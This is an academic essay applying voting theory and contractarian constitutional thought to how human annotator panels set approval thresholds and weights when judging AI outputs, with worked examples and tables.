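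Supermajority rules also favour the default, though less strongly than unanimity does. In an example from Michael Munger and Georg Vanberg's *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (2021), three of five voters want a change, but the existing arrangement stays because the rule requires two-thirds. It also stays if all five reverse their preferences. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority is the only rule for two options that treats the options equally, treats the voters equally and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

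Strict thresholds, which people often defend as a protection for minorities, may protect the wrong one. Suppose there are eight annotators, three in group A, three in group B and two in group C, and each group votes together. If five approvals are enough, any two groups can pass an output. If six are required, A and B must both approve, and C's votes no longer matter because A and B can pass an output without C. C gets a veto only when the requirement reaches seven.

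Schwartzberg makes a similar complaint about real institutions. A supermajority rule protects any minority large enough to block a decision, whether that minority is vulnerable or privileged. Opponents of civil rights used the filibuster in the US Senate in this way. She accepts that majorities can also be unjust, as when 52.3% of California's voters took away the right of same-sex couples to marry in 2008.

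### Two defaults in AI evaluation

An AI panel has a default at each stage. At the operating stage, the default is usually to withhold an answer unless enough annotators approve it. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan’s Communitarian Contractarianism* finds the same default in *The Calculus of Consent*, where nobody may act until everyone has declined to veto the action. Withholding an answer favours people whom the answer might harm over people who needed it.

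A platform might instead leave a comment up unless its panel agrees to remove it. A unanimity rule then lets one group keep an abusive comment online, however much it hurts the others. The objection ratio avoids this because it compares the losses on both sides, whichever outcome is the default. If λ = 3, the panel should remove a comment once more than a quarter of the annotators object to it.

At the constitutional stage, the default is the developer's present settings. Suppose groups A, B and C consider adopting equal weights with a threshold of 0.6, and the change needs everyone's consent. As before, the table shows how many verdicts match each group's own judgment.

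| Rule | A | B | C | Would all three agree to move to equal weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 3 | 4 | 3 | Yes, each gains one match |
| A has half the weight, threshold 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | No, A loses one match |
| Equal weights, threshold 0.6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Already in force |

If the developer starts with unanimity, all three groups agree to equal weights. If it starts by giving A half the weight, A refuses to switch to equal weights, even though B and C would each gain and the total number of matches would rise from 12 to 13. The two cases differ only in the developer's initial choice, which none of the groups had to consent to.

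A refuses only because it knows which outputs it would win and lose. If the groups chose before anyone knew which of them would be A, each could expect an average of 4 matches under the unequal weights and 4⅓ under equal ones, so they would all agree to the change. The default therefore has most influence when the parties can predict how a change would affect them, as a developer with years of voting records can.

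### The contractarian reply

*The Status Quo in Contractarian-Constitutionalist Perspective* (Vanberg, 2004) describes the claim that unanimity protects the status quo as one of the most common and persistent objections to the contractarian approach. The objection comes from different political directions. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, quoted in a Mises Institute article, thought the unanimity rule seemed libertarian but in fact supported whatever status quo existed.

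Buchanan answered in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of his 1975 book *The Limits of Liberty*. He wrote that "we start from here" because any proposal for change has to begin with the existing rules. He denied that this meant approving of those rules, and said that almost anyone would privately prefer some alternative. The economist Peter Boettke, writing for Liberty Fund, likewise reads Buchanan's status quo as a starting point for analysis, with no moral weight.

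Buchanan also explained why people with an advantage might agree to give some of it up. In his example, two people living in conflict would have 10 and 2 units of goods, and an agreement raises these to 15 and 7. Later the richer one comes to believe that renewed conflict would leave each of them with 6, so he may accept a new division of 13 and 9 to make his position more secure. A developer might similarly give other groups more weight if it expected annotators to quit, customers to leave or a regulator to intervene. But a group's share would then depend on how much trouble it could cause, and people who cannot threaten the developer would gain nothing, however serious their objections.

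Munger and Vanberg concede that the objection is serious, but they ask critics how they would judge a change legitimate without relying on agreement. Majoritarians can offer two standards, the sum of people's satisfaction and equal respect for their judgments. A contractarian can reject both as values that some people would impose on others. Yet requiring unanimity for change also imposes the existing rule on everyone who wants to replace it.

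Reform must begin from the present settings, as the reply says, but people can start there and decide by majority vote, without everyone's consent. The contractarian standard also applies unevenly, since a developer can adopt its settings without anyone's agreement, while others need unanimous agreement to replace them. Buchanan himself accepted that people feel little moral commitment to rules they only inherited. He suggested judging such rules by whether people could expect to do as well in a new negotiation. Annotators and users could apply that test to a developer's settings, and C, with three matches out of six, might reasonably conclude that A's double weight fails it.

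Contractarians can soften their position by separating the first agreement from later changes. Viktor Vanberg, in a contribution to Liberty Fund's online discussion, points out that the founders of a club or business may have good reason to give up their veto over later changes to its rules. People who join later accept that arrangement by joining. Annotators could accept it in the same way, and users who dislike the rules may be able to switch to another chatbot. But this reasoning doesn't cover someone harmed by an answer that a chatbot gave to a stranger, because that person never joined anything and cannot leave.

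Stable rules also have advantages. *Counting the Many* gives the usual ones, which are that people can plan and don't have to keep renegotiating how they make decisions. A developer that changed its threshold every month could not compare one model's acceptance rate with the next. Schwartzberg would protect stability through "complex-majoritarian" procedures, such as requiring two majority votes, separated in time, to amend a constitution. Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, objects that this brings back the status-quo bias she criticises. It does, but the bias is milder, because a delay gives people time to reconsider without letting a minority block the change for good.

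A panel could also agree to negotiate from a different default. If equal weights took effect whenever the groups missed a deadline, A could no longer keep its advantage by refusing to agree. A ban on releasing anything until the groups agreed would put pressure on the developer, but it would let any one group hold out for special treatment. Majority voting on the settings gives the default almost no advantage except in a tie. However, the community must first decide who may vote, and Rae's result applies only after it has done so. A developer that recruits its own annotators could change the majority by changing whom it hires.

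## The expert position: weights should follow competence

Defenders of expert weighting treat an annotator's judgment as evidence, whereas majoritarians treat it as a preference or as an opinion that deserves equal respect. Whether two household cleaners give off a toxic gas when mixed does not depend on anyone's preferences. If one annotator is right about such questions nine times out of ten and another does little better than chance, counting them equally wastes information and may get someone hurt. On this view, the weights are technical quantities that a competent evaluator can estimate without a vote.

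In *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, Mulligan proposes extending the vote as widely as possible and weighting each citizen's vote by competence. He expects this to produce better political outcomes than democracy does. Competence weighting may be easier to justify for annotators judging AI outputs, since they are doing a job and don't have a citizen's claim to an equal vote.

### From accuracy to weights

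In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights for a group whose members have the same objectives but differ in their ability to find the right course of action. They had firms and committees in mind, but the same method works for a panel that judges AI outputs.

Suppose an output is either acceptable or harmful. Annotator i judges it correctly with probability pᵢ in both cases, and the annotators make their mistakes independently. An approval from annotator i is then pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely if the output is acceptable as if it is harmful. For someone who is right 90% of the time, this factor is nine. An objection counts by the same factor in the other direction. Because the mistakes are independent, an evaluator can multiply the factors to get the evidence of the whole panel. Logarithms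 turn the product into a sum, in which each annotator's vote has the weight

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

If acceptable and harmful outputs are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the panel should accept an output when the approvals carry more total weight than the objections. An annotator who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, since their approval is a reason to reject.

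The table applies the formula to two panels of three.

| Competences | Weights | If the first annotator disagrees with the other two | Accuracy of the first alone | Accuracy with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.20, 0.41, 0.41 | the first prevails, 2.20 against 0.81 | 90% | 79.2% |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.39, 0.85, 0.85 | the other two prevail, 1.69 against 1.39 | 80% | 82.6% |

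The best rule ignores two of the three annotators on the first panel and gives the same verdicts as a majority vote on the second. Shapley and Grofman (1984) describe a mixed case in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, with five members whose competences are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. One of the best members alone is right 90% of the time, an equal vote 87.7% and a weighted vote 92.7%. Under the weighted vote, the two strongest members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they do not.

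The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, so a unanimous verdict must be mistaken. Annotators with the same training or background may make the same mistakes, in which case adding up their weights overstates the evidence. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters whose judgments are related into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting each bloc as a single voter. On a panel judging AI outputs, a group's weight would then depend on how often its joint verdict is right, however many annotators it has.

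### The value judgment that remains in the threshold

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, drop the assumptions that both kinds of output are equally common and both errors equally bad. Let π be the share of outputs that are acceptable before anyone votes, and let c be the cost of a wrong acceptance divided by the cost of a wrong rejection. The panel should accept an output when

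approving weight − objecting weight > ln c − ln(π/(1 − π)).

If W is the panel's total weight, this corresponds to an acceptance threshold of

q = 1/2 + [ln c − ln(π/(1 − π))]/(2W).

For the panel with competences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, W is 3.08.

| Share of outputs acceptable beforehand (π) | Cost ratio (c) | Threshold (q) | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | any two annotators |
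| 50% | 9 | 0.86 | all three |
| 90% | 9 | 0.50 | any two annotators |
| 50% | 99 | 1.25 | no vote is enough |

In the last row, three approvals make the output about 22 times as likely to be acceptable as harmful. That is not enough to justify accepting it when a wrong acceptance is 99 times as bad as a wrong rejection. Nitzan and Paroush conclude that in such a case the decision maker should not bother consulting the experts.

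An evaluator can estimate π from past outputs and the competences from past judgments, but the cost ratio depends on how many useful chemistry answers are worth one injury. Nitzan and Paroush take it from the preferences of a single decision maker whom the experts advise. A panel judging AI outputs has no such person by default, so somebody must still decide whose preferences count. A toxicologist may know better than anyone whether an answer is dangerous but have no special authority to decide how much danger is acceptable.

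The cost ratio resembles the objection ratio but affects the threshold differently. With an objection ratio of 9, an output needs approval from more than 90% of the panel, whatever its size. But for ten annotators who are each right 70% of the time, with c = 9 and π = 50%, the formula gives a threshold of 0.63, so seven approvals are enough. With a seven-to-three split, the output is about 30 times as likely to be acceptable as harmful. Seven approvals can outweigh a factual mistake by the three objectors, but they don't reduce a loss that the objectors would suffer. A designer therefore needs to know what kind of disagreement a panel has before choosing even the threshold.

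### How well evaluators can estimate competence

The formula requires each annotator's competence, which nobody knows exactly. The most direct way to estimate it is to include test outputs with verified answers and count how often the annotator gets them right. Later outcomes can also help. Procaccia (2017), in *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning*, gives the example of an engineer whose vote should count for more after a prototype she supported succeeds, and for less after one fails. A chatbot's developer may later learn that an accepted answer was harmful, but can't learn from outcomes whether a rejected answer would have been harmless.

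*Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026) proposes a short test on the topic of the decision. Participants write the questions, review one another's and then answer a random selection. Their scores determine their weights, within limits that leave everyone some influence. Manfredi wants the procedure itself to produce the weights because he thinks that presupposing known individual competences is unrealistic and, in a democracy, "normatively problematic". He considers even ten questions a considerable burden, but a test that short is imprecise. Someone who knows 70% of the answers will get six or fewer right about a third of the time, and under the logarithmic formula a score of six would halve their weight.

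Rough estimates of competence often suffice, because many different sets of weights lead to the same decisions. In *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) consider five experts with competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The best weights give an accuracy of 0.9, and equal weights give 0.82. Weighting the experts by how often they agree with a judge who is right only 60% of the time still gives 0.898. But if the judge is wrong more often than right, the same method gives competent experts negative weights.

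Precise weights matter even less if the best ones are nearly equal. In *One person, one weight*, Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi (2022) tested this by simulating groups whose members' competences were drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution between 0.5 and 1. For each group size, they used nine different averages and nine degrees of spread, and compared the best weighted vote with a simple majority vote. In large groups, the best weights were almost always equal or nearly equal, and the two rules almost always chose the same alternative.

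The result depends on how competence is distributed. If most members were either highly skilled or barely better than chance, as on a panel with two toxicologists and many people who are guessing, the best rule could give the skilled members much more power even in large groups. Abramowitz and colleagues add that equal weights are no longer a good approximation when some experts are wrong more often than right. This happens on panels judging AI outputs when a harm is disguised, for example in an allusion that only one annotator in ten understands. A majoritarian and a defender of expert weighting would usually reach the same verdict on outputs that most annotators can assess, so their dispute matters most for specialised or hidden harms.

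### When agreement is used as a measure of accuracy

Many contested outputs have no verified answer, but annotators can still be scored by how often they agree with the panel. Shapley and Grofman report that, under reasonable assumptions, agreement with the majority gives a good approximation of the best weights. They also suggest that where no correct choice exists, "correct" could mean whatever the majority of an infinitely large population would choose. Nitzan and Paroush similarly allow the correct candidate in a beauty contest to be the one most judges support. The mathematics still works with these definitions, but competence now means closeness to the majority, so anyone with unusual values counts as incompetent.

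Groups A, B and C show how quickly this can shift power. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.6, A and C each agree with four of the panel's six verdicts and B agrees with five. If the developer treats these shares as competences, A and C each get a weight of ln 2 = 0.69 and B gets ln 5 = 1.61. B now outweighs the other two together, so with π = 50% and equal error costs, B alone decides every output. If the developer scores the groups again against the new verdicts, B agrees with all six and A and C with three each, which reduces A's and C's weights to zero. Six outputs are too few for a reliable estimate, but a longer list with the same pattern would give the same weights. The votes are no evidence that B knows more. B gains weight because A and C disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with B.

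Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues point out in *Beyond Condorcet* that this kind of scoring is inconsistent, because the new weights can change the verdicts they were based on. Their method estimates how likely each verdict is to be right, re-estimates the voters' competences from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In an example with five voters and ten issues, the full method was right on all ten, while a majority vote and a single round of agreement scoring were each right on six.

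In larger simulations, where competences ranged evenly from 0 to 1, majority voting was right about 70% of the time and the method reached 94% with a record of 100 issues. Most of its errors arose because a voting record fits equally well if every competence p becomes 1 − p, and the method sometimes settled on this mirror image and got every issue wrong. To choose between the two, it has to assume that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong. Two camps of annotators with opposed values would create the same difficulty, because the method could detect the camps from their votes but not tell which one is competent. *Beyond Condorcet* suggests using the method for conflicts of values too, but concedes that unequal and negative weights would face political and cultural difficulties there.

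Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, describes a production labelling pipeline that updates annotators' weights by consensus. Annotators decide whether a product name from a shop receipt belongs to a given category, such as granulated sugar. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. Each vote that matches the weighted consensus raises the annotator's weight by 0.1, up to a maximum of 2, and each vote that doesn't match lowers it by 0.1, down to a minimum of 0. A model trained on the resulting labels can later vote under the same rule, which may reinforce the existing consensus.

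Whether a product is sugar is a question of fact, so consensus is a plausible guide. But in a simulation with artificial annotators, Beskorovainyi found that weighting annotators by their agreement with the consensus barely improved on majority voting. The weight of anyone who agrees with the consensus more often than not rises towards the maximum, so most annotators end up with similar weights. A method that estimates labels and error rates together, similar to the one in *Beyond Condorcet*, was much better at recovering the correct labels.

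Suppose a developer used the same update for jokes that some people find offensive. The weight of an annotator who dissented on 40% of the jokes would still drift towards the maximum. The weight of one who dissented on 60% would fall by 0.02 per joke on average, reach zero after about 50 jokes and stay close to it. The update would treat a thoughtful dissenter the same as a careless annotator.

### Telling factual from evaluative disagreement

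Competence weights are suitable only where annotators disagree about facts. Shapley and Grofman exclude cases in which people's preferences differ too much for them to agree, even in principle, on the criteria for choosing. *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations* similarly assumes that the experts share a system of norms. But Shapley and Grofman observe that many apparent disagreements about ends are really about the likely consequences of an action.

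These restrictions suggest a way to tell factual disagreements from evaluative ones. A disagreement is factual if both sides agree, before seeing the result, on a check that would settle it, and evaluative if it would continue even after they agreed on the results of all such checks. A developer could ask the annotators who disagree what finding would change their minds, check for it, and let them vote again.

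In the exchange about "the lynching tree", a rater who did not recognise the reference might change their vote after learning what it meant. If raters understood it and still disagreed about whether the answer was safe, their disagreement would be evaluative. Many outputs raise both factual and evaluative questions, and a developer can put them to the panel separately. For an answer about poisons, chemists could have more weight on whether the instructions work and how much they add to what is in a textbook, but not on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

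The criterion is harder to apply when nobody can safely run the check, for example on instructions for making a pathogen. The disagreement is still factual, but the developer can measure competence only on similar questions that are safe to test, and skill at those may not carry over. In the second vote, some annotators will keep their verdict out of stubbornness, and a group that expects its weight to be cut has a reason to reject every proposed check. Both would lead the developer to classify too many disagreements as evaluative.

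Written guidelines cause a different problem. If annotators accept a definition of harassment but disagree about whether it covers a particular message, the developer can score them against the rulings of whoever wrote the definition. A high score shows that an annotator can apply the definition as its writers intended, but not that the writers drew the line in the right place.

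## The sceptical position: choosing the rule is choosing the outcomes

Even if a panel's experts are perfectly weighted, someone must decide how much risk is acceptable, and people disagree about that. Contractarians would have people settle it at the constitutional stage. Sceptics doubt that this helps, because people who disagree about outputs will disagree about the threshold and the weights for the same reasons.

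Two arguments support this doubt, and people often confuse them. According to the regress argument, a rule for choosing rules needs a further rule, and so on without end. According to the inheritance argument, people who disagree about outcomes will also disagree about the rule if they can foresee what it will produce. A panel could stop the regress by fixing a voting procedure for the threshold, but its members would still disagree about the threshold if they knew which outputs each setting would admit. People who knew nothing about future outputs would not have that disagreement, but they would still need a way to combine their votes.

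### The regress

Suppose groups A, B and C disagree about the threshold and decide to vote on it. They must first choose between a majority vote and a unanimous one, and if they disagree about that too, they need another vote.

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock admit that combining people's choices of a constitution requires a rule, and that somebody must choose this rule too. They write, "We prefer to put this issue aside", and assume unanimity at the last stage.

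The assumption is less arbitrary than it looks, because if everyone prefers a new threshold to the present one, the change passes whether the group requires a majority, two-thirds or unanimity. But people may all prefer either of two new thresholds to the present one and still disagree about which to adopt. And if some people prefer the present threshold, requiring unanimity lets them keep it, as majoritarians complain.

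Choosing a rule can also be harder than choosing a verdict. A verdict either accepts or rejects one output. A rule for three groups must assign a verdict to each of the eight possible patterns of approval, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If an extra approval may never turn an acceptance into a rejection, 20 rules remain. People who could not agree on a verdict may find it no easier to agree on one of these rules.

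Barbera and Jackson compare the problem to the chicken and the egg, because existing rules determine which changes are possible and are the result of earlier changes. Economists usually handle such circles by looking for an equilibrium, here a rule that people would keep if they voted on it under its own terms. In Barbera and Jackson's model, a constitution can have one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for amendments. In a footnote, they consider adding a rule for amending those two, then a rule for amending that one, and point out that the model in effect uses the amendment threshold at every higher level. A panel could likewise require eight votes out of ten to change its threshold and eight out of ten to change that requirement. It would then have a procedure for every later dispute, but still no reason for having chosen eight.

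Another reply is that people need not have chosen a rule at all. *Constitutional stability*, in the journal *Constitutional Political Economy*, discusses Russell Hardin's idea that constitutions are coordinating devices rather than contracts, which helps explain how they become self-enforcing. Drivers keep to one side of the road because other drivers do, regardless of who picked the side. A threshold of 0.6 could last in the same way if engineers, annotators and auditors all planned their work around it. The regress would then do no practical harm, because nobody would have to trace the rule's authority back to an earlier vote. But people can also coordinate on an unfair rule.

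### Deciding without an agreed rule

A group can also try to reach a verdict without choosing a rule. In *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, Dietrich (2005) asks each member to name the procedure they consider right. The group applies all these procedures to the same votes and adopts the option selected by the procedures of the largest number of members. He assumes that a group's own views on procedure should determine how it combines its votes, whatever theorists recommend.

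In his example, 30 people elect one of four candidates. Ten of them favour plurality voting, ten the Borda count and ten the Hare system, which eliminates the weakest candidates one by one. Candidate 1 wins under plurality and candidate 2 under both other procedures, so candidate 2 is the legitimate choice by 20 to 10. If 14 people favour plurality and eight favour each of the others, candidate 2 is still the legitimate choice, by 16 to 14. But a vote on the procedures themselves would then pick plurality, which elects candidate 1.

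When a panel with an odd number of members disagrees only about its threshold, Dietrich's method gives the same results as the median proposal, because a lower threshold accepts everything that a higher one does. Suppose five people must decide how many of ten annotators have to approve an output, and they favour 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Three of the five thresholds accept an output with seven approvals, but only two accept one with six. The method therefore accepts outputs with at least seven approvals.

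The person who favours nine gains nothing by asking for ten, since the median stays at seven. But if they badly want to release an output with six approvals, they can pretend to favour six, which lowers the median to six and lets the output pass. Dietrich calls his method highly manipulable for this reason. He suggests collecting people's views on procedure once, before any concrete case comes up, when they have little basis for strategy. The method therefore works best under the same uncertainty that Buchanan and Tullock relied on.

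Dietrich's method also works poorly when some options are obviously closer together than others. He imagines three people whose procedures tell them to build two houses, one house and none, respectively. The method gives a three-way tie, although one house is the natural compromise. A panel choosing between releasing an answer, releasing it with a warning and withholding it could end in the same kind of tie. The problem cannot arise if the only verdicts are accept and reject.

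Dietrich's method shortens the regress but does not remove it. He assumes people agree on which procedures anyone may name, and he gives every member's view of procedure equal weight. Someone who thinks toxicologists should have more say over the threshold for chemistry answers would reject the equal weighting, and the group would need some way to settle the objection.

### How a quarrel over outcomes becomes a quarrel over rules

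The inheritance argument comes from the political scientist William Riker. Theorists of his generation looked for an equilibrium of tastes, an option that no majority would want to replace, and found that one rarely exists. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, Riker (1980) recommended studying institutions instead, because they show more regularity. But he described them as "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". Institutions last longer than a single decision, but people made them to get the outcomes they wanted and can remake them.

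An institution's rules can favour some outcomes over others. For example, three groups choose how a chatbot should treat a certain kind of medical question.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | answer fully | answer in part | refuse |
| B | answer in part | refuse | answer fully |
| C | refuse | answer fully | answer in part |

Group C would rather refuse, but thinks a partial answer is more dangerous than a full one. A majority therefore prefers a full answer to a partial one (A and C), a partial answer to a refusal (A and B), and a refusal to a full answer (B and C). Whichever option the groups adopt, two of the three want to replace it with the same alternative.

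The groups could break the cycle by fixing an order of voting, in which two policies compete first and the winner faces the third. If everyone votes for the policy they prefer in each round, the policy that enters last always wins. For example, a full answer beats a partial one and then loses to refusal. Once the groups notice this, each ranks the three possible orders by which policy would win, so a majority vote on the order produces the same cycle.

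*Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* (Cox and McCubbins, 1993) describes how this argument affected research on the US House of Representatives. Political scientists had explained the House's stable policies by features of its structure, such as committees that could veto bills and a Speaker who controlled the agenda. Riker objected that members choose the structure too. If they can foresee the policies it leads to, their choice of structure will be as unstable as their choice of policies.

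Making the rules harder to amend may not help. After adopting its standing rules, the House can change them only by unanimous consent, by a vote of more than two-thirds to suspend the rules, or on a report from its Rules Committee. But the Constitution gives Congress full power over its own rules, so on Riker's view a bare majority could override these restrictions. Similarly, an AI developer that promises not to change its threshold could break that promise unless somebody outside the company can enforce it.

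Cox and McCubbins discuss three replies to Riker's argument. Kenneth Shepsle pointed out in 1986 that the argument assumes a known, one-to-one relation between rules and policies. If a rule can lead to several policies, or if nobody is sure which one it will lead to, people's preferences over rules need not match their preferences over policies. Cautious people will then tend to keep the rule they know.

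A second reply is that changing the rules takes effort, so a new majority will form only if its members gain enough to justify that effort. Critics complain that this can explain anything, because nobody measures the effort separately from the stability it is supposed to explain. Cox and McCubbins themselves emphasise party discipline. House Democrats who defied their caucus on key rules risked being expelled from it and losing their committee seats and seniority.

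Effort and discipline explain why people keep a rule even when they would prefer another. Shepsle goes further in his reply, arguing that people who can't tell what a rule will produce have less to disagree about. Buchanan and Tullock themselves rely on a similar idea, the veil of uncertainty. A panel can easily lose that protection if good records let its members predict what a rule will produce.

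### When everyone already knows the votes

Barbera and Jackson consider what happens if people vote on the threshold just before they vote on a single decision, when they already know what they want. Suppose a panel has n annotators, m of whom approve the pending output. Accepting an output requires s approvals, and changing s also requires s votes.

If m is less than s, the panel is about to reject the output. The m supporters would like to lower the requirement so that the output passes, but that takes s votes and they have only m. Everyone else prefers the present rule because it gives them the rejection they want.

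If m is at least s, the panel is about to accept the output. The n − m objectors would like to raise the requirement above m, but as long as s is more than half of n, there are fewer than s of them, so they fail as well.

If there are ten annotators and seven must approve, an output with five approvals fails. A motion to lower the requirement to five also fails, because only the same five people vote for it. An output with eight approvals passes, and the two annotators who oppose it cannot raise the requirement to nine. The existing threshold therefore prevents any change to the threshold that would alter the result.

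This does not hold for low thresholds, although Barbera and Jackson state it for every threshold. Suppose an output needs three approvals from a panel of ten, and the panel splits five to five. Changing the threshold also takes three votes, so the five objectors can raise it to six and block the output. Barbera and Jackson do note elsewhere that under such low thresholds two opposed halves could keep reversing each other's decisions.

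The argument also depends on using the same threshold for outputs and for amendments. If an output needs seven approvals but six votes can change that number, six supporters can lower the requirement to six and then pass their output.

Barbera and Jackson conclude that votes on rules are interesting only while people are uncertain about what they will want. Sceptics can go further and argue that once people know their preferences on a pending output, voting on the threshold just repeats the vote on the output, so the constitutional stage adds nothing.

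AI evaluation is unusually exposed to this problem because a rated dataset records who approved each output. Anyone with the file can compute which outputs each combination of threshold and weights would admit, whereas the founders of a state can't look up the bills that its parliament will debate in 20 years. Of the 104 raters who judged the exchange about "the lynching tree", 43 either called it safe or were unsure. If "unsure" counts as approval, a threshold of 0.4 accepts the exchange and a threshold of 0.5 rejects it. A person who knows this can't treat the choice between the two thresholds as an abstract question.

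Such a file also supplies most of what Buchanan and Tullock thought a person would need to support a partisan rule. Four of their six conditions are that the person can predict which issues will come up, can predict how the best general rule would decide some of them, dislikes some of those decisions, and has another rule that would do better on them. The other two are that the person's gains on those issues exceed the losses on all the others, and that everyone else agrees to the rule. Buchanan and Tullock accepted that the first four may often hold, and relied on the last two.

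### Why a batch of outputs is different

The condition about gains and losses matters because a threshold applies to many outputs at once. Suppose five annotators have the full record of their votes and are considering lowering the requirement from four approvals to three. Only the five outputs with exactly three approvals would change from rejection to acceptance.

| Output | Approve | Object | Votes to lower the requirement if this were the only output |
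|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 3 of the 4 needed |
| Q | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5 | 3 of the 4 needed |
| R | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 | 3 of the 4 needed |
| S | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 3 of the 4 needed |
| T | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 3 of the 4 needed |

Every proposal to lower the requirement fails when the outputs are considered one at a time, as Barbera and Jackson's argument predicts. But across all five outputs, lowering it gives each annotator three acceptances they want and two they do not. If an unwanted acceptance is no worse than an unwanted rejection, all five vote for the change without needing a veil of uncertainty. For the same reason, groups A, B and C could give up unanimity even with full knowledge of their six outputs. This is consistent with Barbera and Jackson, whose model covers a single choice between two options and who list the lack of repetition among its simplifications.

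In general, a person gains from a lower threshold if g > λh, where g is the number of newly accepted outputs they approve, h is the number they object to, and λ is the objection ratio. In the example, g is 3 and h is 2, so the agreement holds as long as λ is below 1.5. If annotators 4 and 5 objected to all five outputs, they would gain nothing and lose five times. Each output would still have the same number of approvals, but the proposal would get only three votes and fail. Full knowledge is a much greater obstacle to agreement when the same people keep losing than when the losses rotate.

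Annotators could try to reach the same result by trading votes. Annotator 4 might support P in return for annotator 1's support for R. But once R had passed, annotator 4 could go back on the deal. A common threshold avoids this problem because all the exchanges happen at once.

The batch reply conflicts with one of the contractarians' own recommendations. They favour different rules for different classes of decisions, but each new category makes the batch smaller and leaves fewer gains to offset the losses. If the panel put outputs P to T in five separate categories and voted on each threshold separately, all five proposals would fail again. People who can see the votes may also fight over the categories, since moving an output to another category can change its verdict.

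Uncertainty and a mixed batch both answer the inheritance argument, because each reduces the disagreement that people bring to the choice of a rule. But a group still needs a way to count votes on the threshold when some members object. This problem is the regress, and the equilibrium, coordination and counting replies address it without reducing the disagreement. When a batch benefits everyone, as outputs P to T do, the group can ignore the regress too, because any sensible way of voting would approve the change.

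### What moving a dispute to the rules can change

Sceptics are right that a conflict of values can survive the move to the constitutional stage, but the move can change how people pursue it. A group that wants to block one joke can vote against that joke. If it must ask for a higher threshold instead, that threshold will also block jokes the group likes, so the group has less to gain from a self-serving proposal. Buchanan and Tullock make a related point about legislation. The more a law has to treat everyone alike, the less each person has to fear from being outvoted, and the looser the decision rule they can accept.

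People can also commit to a rule before they see the ratings. If a developer publishes its threshold before the annotators start work, it cannot easily lower the threshold when a model it favours falls short. Voting records from an earlier model weaken this protection, as they weaken the veil of uncertainty.

A published threshold is easier to criticise than a long series of unexplained verdicts. It can also hide what is at stake, as when A objects to one output and responds by demanding more weight. A developer can prevent some of this by publishing the outputs that would get different verdicts under the proposed settings. That makes the choice more honest, but it also removes uncertainty that helped keep people from quarrelling over outcomes. Publishing examples from a comparable set, while withholding the outputs the panel will judge, would preserve some of the visibility and some of the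 uncertainty.

A panel that sets its threshold once also has fewer disputes, because it does not have to argue over how much approval is enough for each of 10,000 outputs. But the dispute over the threshold has much higher stakes, so people will try harder to win it than they would a dispute over any one output.

Moving the dispute does not settle how much an objection should count. A threshold of 0.75 makes one objection count as much as three approvals, whether people choose the number before or after they see the outputs. Two people behind the veil may have no idea whether they will be supporters or objectors and still disagree, because one thinks an unwanted acceptance is three times as bad as an unwanted rejection and the other thinks the two are equally bad. The discussion of how rules work, on which Buchanan and Tullock relied, would not help them, because they may already agree completely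 about how a threshold of 0.75 works.

A vote on the rules also cannot settle who belongs to the panel. Barbera and Jackson assume a fixed population of voters, Dietrich takes the group as given, and unanimity requires a list of the people who must consent. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.6, groups A, B and C accept outputs 1 to 4. If a fourth group joins with an equal weight and objects to all of them, support for any output that only two of the original groups approve drops from 0.67 to 0.5. The panel then rejects outputs 2, 3 and 4, although the threshold has not changed. The original three groups could not have decided whether to admit the fourth without first deciding whether it should have a vote on its own admission.

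## Why thresholds are easier to agree on than group weights

After a panel's membership is fixed, its groups must still choose a threshold and a set of weights. Contractarians rely on a "veil of uncertainty" to make agreement possible, meaning that people don't know how a rule will affect them when they choose it. But the groups are much less uncertain about how weights will affect them than about how a threshold will.

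A threshold with equal weights is an anonymous rule, meaning that it depends only on how many groups approve an output. If A and B swapped all their judgments, every verdict would stay the same. But when someone proposes giving A half the weight, everyone can tell before seeing any outputs that A will get its way more often.

For each of six rules, the table shows how many verdicts match the judgments that groups A, B and C each made earlier on the same six outputs. The rules with unequal weights use a threshold of 0.6.

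| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, one approval needed | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Equal weights, two approvals needed (threshold 0.6) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Equal weights, three approvals needed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| A has 0.5, B and C have 0.25 each | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| B has 0.5, A and C have 0.25 each | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| C has 0.5, A and B have 0.25 each | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |

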